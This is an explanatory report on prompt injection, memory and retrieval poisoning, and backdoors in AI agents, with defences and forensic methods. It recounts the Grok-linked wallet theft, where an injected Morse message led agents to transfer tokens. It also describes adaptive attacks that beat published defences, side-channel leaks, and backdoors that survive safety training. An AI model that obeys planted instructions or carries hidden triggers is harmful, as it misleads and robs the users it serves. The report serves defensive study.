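In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and some of their answers linked to the network's pages. NewsGuard concluded that the network had infected Western AI tools with Russian propaganda.

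Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disagreed in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. When they questioned four chatbots, about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They argued that these references appear mainly when there is little reliable coverage of a narrow claim, so the search returns whatever is available. They attributed the problem to this lack of good information rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

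NewsGuard's method explains some of the difference between the two rates. It chose claims that the network was known to promote, and it used neutral questions, leading questions and requests written as a propagandist might write them. Its rate therefore measures how chatbots respond to adversarial testing and overstates what an ordinary user would see.

Neither study can establish how the claims reached the chatbots. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has probably just fetched it, but one that repeats the claim without searching may have learned it in training, either from the network's pages or from other sites that spread the same story. Telling these possibilities apart would require access to the training data or a comparison with a model trained without the network's pages.

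The explanations also overlap, because people can manipulate a search system by filling a gap that honest writers have left, as Germain did with the hot-dog article. Evidence supports the claim that chatbots sometimes pass on the network's material to users, though the *Misinformation Review* study gives good reason to doubt that this happens often. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the network has changed what the models themselves have learned about the world.

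### A theft, and why there are so few on record

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the attacker posted a Morse code message that led Grok and a trading agent called Bankrbot to transfer 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. An AI system wrote the OECD summary, but Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, describes the same method and puts the loss at $150,000.

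This theft is confirmed harm from prompt injection, but it differs from the kettle company's hidden sentence because the attacker could write to Grok in public, as any X user can, instead of waiting for an agent to come across a planted page. The theft also didn't depend on memory, and public reports don't seem to include a comparable loss from a poisoned memory.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection wouldn't make OWASP's top ten if the list went by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be partly right, but recorded incidents would also be low if attackers had seldom tried anything serious, which is what Google's scan suggests for the public web.

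Incident counts are also a poor way to find attacks that victims don't notice. The owner of a stolen wallet notices the missing money, but a shopper who buys the second-best kettle on a manipulated assistant's advice has no reason to suspect anything and wouldn't know where to report it.

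## Which defences work when the attacker knows about them?

Defences that rely on a model or a detector to recognise planted text usually fail once an attacker studies them. Rules that ordinary software enforces on an agent's actions have held up better so far, but few researchers have attacked them hard, and the rules often block useful work too.

A defender can step in at several points between the moment an agent reads the kettle company's hidden sentence and the moment it buys the kettle:

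| Defence | How it works | What an attacker who knows about it can try |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking instructions by source | Training rewards the model for following the operator and user over outside text | Wording unlike the attacks used in training |
| Marking outside text | Software puts markers around outside text or repeats the user's request after it | Presenting the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task |
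| Detectors | A separate program looks for injections before the model acts on the text | Text that the detector scores as normal |
| Limits on actions | Software outside the model checks each tool call against rules | Harm that the rules allow |
| Human approval | The user confirms risky actions | A request that looks routine |
| Memory checks | The system screens notes when it saves or recalls them | A note that looks useful and harmless |

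### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

Developers often test a defence on a benchmark such as AgentDojo, whose attacks predate the defence. A defence can score well by blocking the wording of those attacks and still fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two methods of marking text had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against them. The 12 also included specially trained models and detectors, and none was robust.

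These figures don't predict how often a kettle company would succeed, because the team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each defence. Some of the 12 defences were also meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, which is a different problem. But the results do show that the original near-zero rates measured resistance only to the particular attacks tested, not to an attacker who adapts to the defence.

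Later tests have found the same pattern, though not always as strongly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

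*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but secrets are easier to filter than false claims, because a program can search an answer for a password it already knows but can't be given a list of every false claim.

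In the most recent test, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tried to make seven current models call a tool unrelated to the user's task. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust, resisted in 66% of scenarios when the attacker could make up to 320 attempts at each. None of the others resisted in more than 10%.

As in Anthropic's tests with Shade, the attacker's strength made a large difference. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Argon, it resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. When Argon attacked itself, the share of scenarios in which it resisted fell to 87%.

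The requested actions were mostly harmless, so a model might resist dangerous ones more often. The Google DeepMind team also switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, so the results apply to the models rather than to Google's products.

### How CaMeL blocks a payment

Defences outside the model limit what an injection can do if it succeeds. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes its two models. A planning model writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order. A quarantined model reads outside text but can't change the program.

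Suppose a customer asks an assistant to pay a repair bill that a kettle workshop emailed. An attacker has sent a fake bill with a different account number.

1. The planning model writes a program from the customer's request alone. The program finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. The planning model hasn't read the email, so the email can't add a step.
2. The software fetches the email and labels its text as coming from an outside sender.
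3. The quarantined model extracts the amount and account number. An injection could make it return the wrong values, but it has no tools with which to do anything else. Both values keep the email's label.
4. Before the payment, the software checks a rule that the recipient must come from the user or the user's saved payees. The account number came from an email, so the software blocks the payment.

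Labels follow the data through any calculation. If the program combines two values, x and y, the result carries the labels of both:

label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

For example, if a delivery charge from a web page is added to an amount from an email, the total is labelled as coming from both. Labels can also record who may read a value, so another rule can stop the assistant from sending a private file to a stranger.

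The payment rule works even if nobody recognises the attack. It would also block an honest bill from a new workshop until the customer approved the recipient. The rule covers only the recipient, so if the attacker imitates a saved payee and inflates the bill, the right account receives too much money unless another rule limits the amount.

### What such systems cannot stop

CaMeL doesn't protect the customer from a false summary. If the customer asks which kettle lasts longest, the quarantined model may read the invented review and report its claim. The assistant then gives the wrong answer without making any forbidden tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's goals explicitly exclude this problem. CaMeL therefore does little to stop a company that only wants its product recommended.

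Information can also leak through what a program does rather than what it sends, which security researchers call a side channel. For example, if a program opens an outside web page only when the user's bank balance is above a certain amount, the page's owner learns something about the balance from the visit alone. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side-channel leaks against CaMeL itself.

The labels can be wrong from the start, because these systems normally trust whatever the user types. If an attacker persuades a user to paste in some text, the software labels it as the user's own words. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a similar problem between agents. One agent reads a poisoned database entry and correctly treats it as untrusted, but then passes the text on in a message. The next agent's planning model reads that message directly, as if it were a trusted request.

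*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the argument for CaMeL's security is based on its design, without a formal proof. A mistake in the rules or the software could therefore leave a gap that isn't apparent from the design.

### Have these systems faced a serious attacker?

Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that enforce rules outside the model, including CaMeL. They warn that the strong published results come mostly from fixed benchmarks, the same kind of test that had made earlier defences look safe. Their warning is more persuasive because they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this type.

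On AgentDojo, CaMeL allowed no successful injections of the kind it is designed to stop. It completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Progent, which checks the name and inputs of each tool call against a list of permissions, reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%.

The claim in the paper's summary that every such system has faced only fixed attacks is too strong. According to the paper's later sections, Progent's creators tried adaptive attacks themselves, which succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, and AgentDyn's creators retested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks. The field still lacks a standard test in which independent attackers try to beat all of these systems.

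Narisetty and colleagues ran an initial adaptive attack on Progent, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three of AgentDojo's settings. By default, Progent uses a language model to write and update its permissions, so the attack was designed to make that model allow the harmful action.

| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under fixed attack, without / with Progent |
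|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% / 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% / 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% / 28.5% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one on Slack. The team suspects that disguising the action from the model that writes permissions also made the command less forceful to the agent. If so, the low success rates partly reflect a weak attack. The defence's drawback is clearest in the office results, where Progent halved the number of completed tasks but had no measurable security benefit, because no attack succeeded even without it.

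*INFUSE* (October 2026) reported less favourable results for Progent and a simplified check based on CaMeL, which it tested on agents that run commands on a computer. In nine of ten comparisons, the defence did not clearly reduce attack success. One likely reason is that a single command-line tool can do almost anything, so permission to use it allows a great deal of harm. The results apply only to these adaptations, since the full version of CaMeL replaces much more of the agent.

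### When a defence ignores what the task needs

A benchmark can also overstate how well a protected agent does its job. If the user's request specifies every step, a defence can make the agent ignore everything it reads without hurting its performance. But many real tasks depend on outside text. For example, a user may ask the agent to follow a setup guide, or to buy a kettle only if the product page offers a two-year guarantee.

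Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 defences and judged that 34 couldn't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. They then built AgentPI, a benchmark with five types of such task, and tested eight defences on it using GPT-4o-mini.

Progent and another defence, MELON, stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool. They did little against attacks that changed an account number, invented a fact that decided whether the user's condition was met, or corrupted a comparison. In those cases the agent used a permitted tool for what looked like a good reason. A CaMeL rule could catch the changed account number, but a false statement about a guarantee would still lead to the wrong purchase.

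Progent's protection made the agent much less useful. Even without an attack, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks, and it finished in about 79% of the usual time because it was refusing early. Task Shield, which uses a second model to check whether each action serves the user's request, took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Simple markers around outside text had little effect on speed or usefulness, but they gave little protection.

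GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly small model, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. The conflict between safety and usefulness is more likely to persist. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that it can't be eliminated, because whether an agent should act on outside text depends on the context, and an attacker can always invent a context in which a forbidden action looks appropriate. Tightening the rules to prevent this will also block some legitimate actions.

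The argument is strongest against defences that depend on judging what is appropriate. A rule against paying anyone outside a saved list applies whatever story the attacker tells. But the rule is inconvenient when a real workshop changes its bank account, because it blocks payments to the new account too.

### Asking the user

CaMeL and some similar systems handle such exceptions by asking the user to approve the action. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 41 defences relied on people, either to approve actions or to write the rules. Narisetty and colleagues argue that attackers can deceive the person approving an action and that people tire of frequent requests. They offer no measurements, and how much protection approval provides is still unknown.

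How the customer is asked to confirm a payment probably matters. A customer who has to confirm the exact account number and amount may notice a problem. If the agent only asks whether to continue, an ordinary "yes" can help the attacker, as it did in Dash and colleagues' memory tests. Software outside the model should write the confirmation message, because a model that has followed an injection may describe the payment misleadingly.

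Approval works less well for memory. An assistant may save many notes a week, and a user who sees a note that they prefer a certain brand may not remember whether they said so.

### Telling a model what not to save

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four ways of telling a model not to save memories on instructions from an outside document. The first added plain warnings to the system prompt. The second used software that repeatedly rewrote the warnings to stop attacks that had succeeded. The third wrapped the document in markers and added a strict reminder. The fourth combined these markers with the plain warnings.

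The team then ran its original attack and a version adapted to the defended prompt. The table shows how often each model used its memory tool to save a false memory meant to change its behaviour in conversation. The first figure in each pair is for the original attack and the second is for the adapted one.

| Model | No defence | Plain warnings | Optimised warnings | Markers | Markers and plain warnings |
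|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
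| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

Optimised warnings worked well against the original attack, which succeeded no more than 6.2% of the time on any model. But the adapted attack succeeded 64.6% of the time on Kimi K2.6. It also did much better than the original on DeepSeek, where the paper gives 21.8% in its text and 25.2% in its table.

A prompt can still protect Kimi, since markers kept the adapted attack to about 3%. On DeepSeek, the markers worked badly and the optimised warnings were the best option. Operators therefore have to test a defence on the model they use, and again after changing models.

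The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original. An attacker can use either one, so the higher figure in each pair is the safer guide. Using the higher figures, the best defence for each model kept the attack's success rate below 4% on five of the six models, all except DeepSeek. Other attackers might succeed more often.

The plain and optimised warnings didn't stop the models from saving memories when a user directly asked them to, which is the most important use of memory. But users may also want an assistant to save useful facts from documents without being asked, and a strict warning could prevent that.

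### Scanners, probes and detectors

A scanner can remove planted text before the assistant reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested how well language models could locate the attack within a document, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1.

The team also trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers as it processes a document. The probes distinguished poisoned documents from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.95 after training on as few as 125 documents. Probes can detect signs that the text alone doesn't reveal, but they need access to the model's internals. Developers and users of open models have this access, but a business that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't. Probes also work less well on models they weren't trained for. Even after the team mathematically aligned the internals of different models, transferred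 probes had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.85.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch attacks at a fixed threshold, as Kumar and Sahaym's padded passages showed for retrieval. Dash and colleagues give the more practical figures for four existing prompt injection detectors, which they tried on memory poisoning:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean inputs wrongly flagged | Obvious attacks caught | Plausible-looking attacks caught |
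|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor (a 2025 research method) | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is poisoned and an assistant reads 100,000 documents. The best detector would catch about 68 of the 100 poisoned documents and wrongly flag 999 clean ones:

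100 × 0.677 ≈ 68

99,900 × 0.01 = 999

About 15 of every 16 warnings would be false. The detector would also miss 32 poisoned documents, most of which would probably contain plausible false claims rather than commands.

Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks helped only a little. Its overall detection rate rose to 47.7%, but its false alarm rate rose to 5.3%. PromptArmor caught fewer attacks after Dash and colleagues adapted it. They conclude that checks belong at the point where an agent writes to memory. A false network policy can look normal in a document, but software can still check whether an outside document should be able to set network policy.

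### Filters on what enters memory

Gao and colleagues tested such filters in *MemPoison*, using 1,227 cases and ten models. Some attacks planted one false record. Others spread a false claim across several records that each looked harmless. A third kind planted an instruction that took effect only in a later situation, such as preparing a monthly report. The table shows how often the poison changed the agent's answer. The last column gives accuracy on the same tasks without poison.

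| Defence | One false record | Spread over several records | Waiting for a later situation | All attacks | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| Language-model judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Source reliability check at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
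| Input moderation | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% | 30.8% | 93.6% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 93.0% |
| Combined filters | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

Sunil and colleagues proposed two defences, input moderation and memory sanitisation. Each cut the overall rate by at least half, but a simple consistency check before saving did better than either.

A filter that examines one record at a time has trouble detecting a claim spread over several. For example, one note might say that a shop sells two ranges of kettle, another that the newer range lasts longer, and a third that a particular company makes the newer range. None of these looks dangerous alone. Checking sources at retrieval helped more against this attack, probably because the attack fails if any piece is missing. The same check had little effect on instructions meant to take effect in a later situation.

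Combining checks at saving and retrieval with a filter for unusual records gave the best result. Every defence in the table did little harm to ordinary answers. A standard filter not in the table, which rejects text with unusual perplexity, lowered accuracy to 61.3% when no poison was present, and attacks still succeeded 58.6% of the time.

The team fixed all the cases in advance, so the attackers could not adapt to the filters. The 10.7% rate may therefore be optimistic.

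### Scoring each note

Torres and colleagues designed a system called AM-Sentry that screens notes when an assistant saves them and again when it recalls them. It offers three levels of strictness for saving. At the lowest, a language model simply decides whether a note is likely to be useful. At the middle level, the model gives the note four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

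usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves the note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore has a risk of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the system rejects it.

The formula is much weaker against false claims, such as the team's email about a colleague's changed address. Contact information has a type score of 0.1, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model considers the address essential but doesn't trust it at all, its usefulness score is 0.6 and the system saves it. If the model considers it only moderately useful, the score falls to 0.3 and the system rejects it. The risk formula can't stop this attack, whoever sends the email. Plain facts have a type score of 0, so their risk is always zero.

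The strictest level uses seven scores and rejects any note that seems able to cause harm by changing the agent's behaviour. It would probably catch the false address but could also reject a real change of address. A second language model then receives the scores and information about the source and looks for signs that the note manipulated the first model.

When the assistant recalls a note, another check removes irrelevant notes, instructions from untrusted sources, claims that contradict trusted information, and claims from outsiders that it can't verify. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced the success of their attack without making the agents less useful. Language models still supply the scores at every level, so an attacker who knows the scoring rules can write notes that score well.

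### Keeping the label on a memory

CaMeL's data labelling can also apply to memory, but summarising makes this difficult. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that when an agent describes a web page in its own words, the note looks like the agent's own harmless memory. A later check of the wording therefore finds nothing wrong.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing the origin of each note in the agent's memory separately, where the model can't rewrite it. The record includes the source, how far to trust it, and each change the system has made to the note. The agent can still use the note as information, but a note based on outside text can't authorise a risky action. For example, the agent could remember an account number from a workshop's email and show it to the customer, but couldn't send money to that account based on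 that memory.

This defence protects a system's actions better than its recommendations. A false note about which kettle lasts longest can still influence a recommendation unless the system also gives less weight to outside sources. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a heavy penalty for untrusted sources can also exclude legitimate evidence, which in this example could include an honest review of a new kettle.

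## How can planted content be traced and removed afterwards?

If planted text has made a shopper's assistant keep recommending one company's kettle, or buy one that nobody asked for, the difficulty of the repair depends on where that text ended up. Operators can usually clean up a conversation or a document collection if they kept good records. Memory is harder to clean because one false note can lead to others. The only sure way to clean a trained model is to retrain it without the poisoned data.

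### Replaying one session

To explain an unwanted purchase, an investigator needs to know what the model read before making it. The log has to contain the system prompt, the user's messages, and every tool result, document and memory exactly as the model received them. Web addresses alone aren't enough, because the product page may have changed since the model read it. The log also has to include the inputs to each tool call and the model's version and settings.

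The investigator can then replay the session in a sandbox, where no real money is spent, leaving out a different piece of text each time. Models don't always respond the same way, so each version needs several runs. If the assistant buys the kettle in 14 of 20 runs with the product page and in none of 20 without it, the page very probably caused the purchase. This test can fail if two pages contain the same instruction, because the assistant may still buy the kettle when either one is removed. Testing each page without the other would reveal this.

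*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a system for RAG that logs a complete trace of each answer and, after an alarm, replays the trace to find the responsible characters within the retrieved text. An operator could then, for example, remove a comment planted below an honest review and keep the review.

### Which document caused the false answer?

A collection may contain millions of documents, so testing each one would take too long. RAGOrigin, a system from *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), starts from a user's report of a question and a wrong answer. It has three steps:

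1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and takes the texts in groups of five. The model answers the question from each group separately. RAGOrigin stops when as many groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer as have reproduced it, which usually leaves a shortlist of no more than a few dozen texts.
2. It gives each text on the shortlist three scores. Similarity compares the text's vector with the question's. Relevance measures how well a small model can predict the question from the text. Influence measures how probable the wrong answer becomes when the text is the only context.
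3. It averages the scores and splits the shortlist into two clusters. It labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

Each score is measured in standard deviations from the shortlist's average, so that the three are comparable:

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) ÷ 3

For example, the fake kettle review might score 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, for an average of 1.2. An honest endurance test might score 0.4, 0.3 and −1.1, for an average of about −0.1. The test is relevant to the question but makes the false answer less likely.

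In the main experiments, across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed less than 1% of poisoned ones. Deleting the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rates from 69–100% to at most 1%. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

An earlier tracing method, RAGForensics, did nearly as well on Natural Questions against attacks that cause false answers. But in four attacks that make a system refuse to answer, it missed 61% to 80% of the poisoned texts because instructions in those texts misled the language model it used as a judge. ContextCite, which *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists as a method for tracing statements to parts of the context, was 64% to 76% accurate.

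These accuracy figures apply to the shortlist, where poisoned content is common. In one test, a method that flagged almost nothing still scored 57%. RAGOrigin's low error rates are therefore more informative than its accuracy of 98% to 100% on Natural Questions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade their own system, for example by adding clean text to the poisoned texts, but its accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 97% or higher. Attackers have few ways to evade it, since text that is less similar to the question is also less likely to be fetched. However, the main tests used five planted texts per question, so they are weaker evidence about attacks that need only one.

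The system also depends on someone noticing the wrong answer and reporting it honestly. A kettle company could report a correct but unflattering answer as false to get the endurance test deleted. The team recommends that a person check the result before anything is removed.

RAGOrigin always splits the shortlist in two, so it will flag some text as poisoned even when none is. To guard against this, the team first asks the model the question without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the documents probably weren't the cause. This check identified 97% of ordinary errors in the team's tests, but it can't distinguish a planted document from a legitimate one that is out of date.

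### Deleting a memory and what came from it

Suppose an assistant's memory contains these three entries:

| Entry | Saved in | Content | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Session 5 | The customer prefers this company's kettles | The company's product page |
| B | Session 9 | Added the company's kettle to the wedding list | Entry A and the customer's request for a list |
| C | Session 14 | The customer usually chooses this company for kitchen equipment | Entry B and a genuine order for the company's toaster |

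The customer finds entry A and deletes it. A week later, the customer asks for a kettle recommendation. The assistant fetches B and C and suggests the same company again. Neither entry mentions the product page, and B is an accurate record of what the assistant did.

One way to find the entries is to compare saved copies of the memory. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues compare the memory before and after the poisoned session to identify every entry the session added or changed. Here, that comparison would find A. Comparing the copies from later sessions would also find B and C, but they would be mixed in with all the legitimate notes saved since then.

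A provenance record like the "Based on" column makes the search much shorter, because the software can follow the links from A to B and from B to C. It should delete A and B, then rebuild C from the toaster order alone. Tracing works less well in assistants that load every memory into every session, because entry A would be in the context whenever the assistant saved anything, so all later notes would appear to depend on it.

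The customer could instead restore the copy saved after session 4. That would remove all three entries, but also everything useful the assistant learned in the next ten sessions.

Yang and colleagues found that, of the tasks that fetched poisoned entries, 18% to 63% fetched some from later sessions, depending on the memory system and the wording of the attack. Deleting only the original entries could therefore leave much of the poison in place. The team didn't test deletion, and deleting the original entries early would leave less time for more poisoned entries to form.

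### What users can see and delete

Users of the main assistants can inspect at least part of what these assistants store about them. The table is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Microsoft's report on "Summarize with AI" buttons.

| Assistant | What users can see | What they can delete | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
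| ChatGPT | A summary, saved memories and, under some answers, the sources used | Saved memories, items in the summary, chats and files | The original chat, if the user deletes only the memory |
| Claude, current version | A list of everything it remembers, by topic | Single topics or the whole memory | Memories from a chat, if the user deletes only the chat |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories, under its personalisation settings | Single memories | The report gives no details |

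Gemini users should check their saved memories directly instead of asking the assistant about them, because its answers were unreliable in live tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

ChatGPT's summary can leave things out, and the sources under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a memory fully to delete both the saved memory and the chat where it began, along with any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

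Users can also test whether memory is affecting an answer. ChatGPT offers temporary chats that don't use existing memories, and Claude lets users pause its memory. If the kettle recommendation repeatedly disappears when memory isn't used, a stored note is a likely cause.

Data exports include Claude's memories, so someone who exports regularly has dated copies to compare. Businesses have less evidence, because Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to their memories and an organisation's owners can't view individual entries in the settings. Turning memory off for the whole organisation deletes everyone's entries at once, so an investigator should export them first.

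### Looking for an unknown trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor may not know what triggers it or what it does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With nothing else to go on, the model often produces text resembling its training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens and collects fragments that keep recurring. It then adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and calculates a score, averaged over those prompts:

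score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × usual answer

Attention measures how much the model draws on the fragment when processing the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and the last term measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger tends to make all three terms low, because the model handles it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and switches to a narrow, unusual response. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments substantially changes the model's behaviour.

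The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters:

| Backdoor | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 |
| Writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |

In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that set off the backdoor but looked nothing like the real trigger. Parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. A defender therefore doesn't need to recover the exact string. The scanner failed when the trigger wasn't among the fragments it collected or didn't make the final ten.

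The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, with 95% confidence. The scanner also relied on some knowledge of the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights for the two tasks, and their final test for the second task looked specifically for insecure code. A defender who doesn't know what to look for would need a more general test.

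A bigger uncertainty is whether the method works on poisoned documents from the web. The team planted its own backdoors through fine-tuning, and half the training examples contained triggers. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens may not reproduce them as readily.

The method is also designed for fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its first step on a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have set it off. When they already knew what the backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers based on meaning for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Some triggers aren't text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that appears when someone fine-tunes the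 model.

### Can more training remove a backdoor?

More training can remove a backdoor, most reliably when the developer knows what the backdoor does, as with the one in Souly and colleagues' tests that made models switch to German. Without that knowledge, the results are mixed. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors they had planted. Training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect.

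Another method, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour, then trains against it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. Researchers can also switch off parts of a model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), this suppressed a backdoor that switched languages, but the features that best detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so a developer could switch off those features and leave the backdoor working.

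It is also hard to confirm that a repair has worked. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, a model whose backdoor is merely harder to find can pass the same tests as a repaired one. The only sure repair is then to retrain from a copy of the model made before the poison entered, leaving out the poisoned documents, which could plant the backdoor again. A business that rents a model can't do any of this and would have to switch to another one.

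### What to record beforehand

Much of the tracing and removal is impossible if nobody kept the right records before the attack. For example, Microsoft's searches for planted "remember us" links cover at most 30 days of raw data, while a false memory can last much longer.

| Task | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Explain an action | The full context, every tool call, and the model's version and settings |
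| Trace a false answer | The question, the answer and, because documents change, a dated copy of the collection |
| Clean a memory | Dated copies, the source of each entry and a list of the entries each session fetched |
| Find a trigger with the scanner | None, but the scanner needs the model's files |
| Retrain a model | The source of each training document, when the model saw it, and earlier copies of the model |
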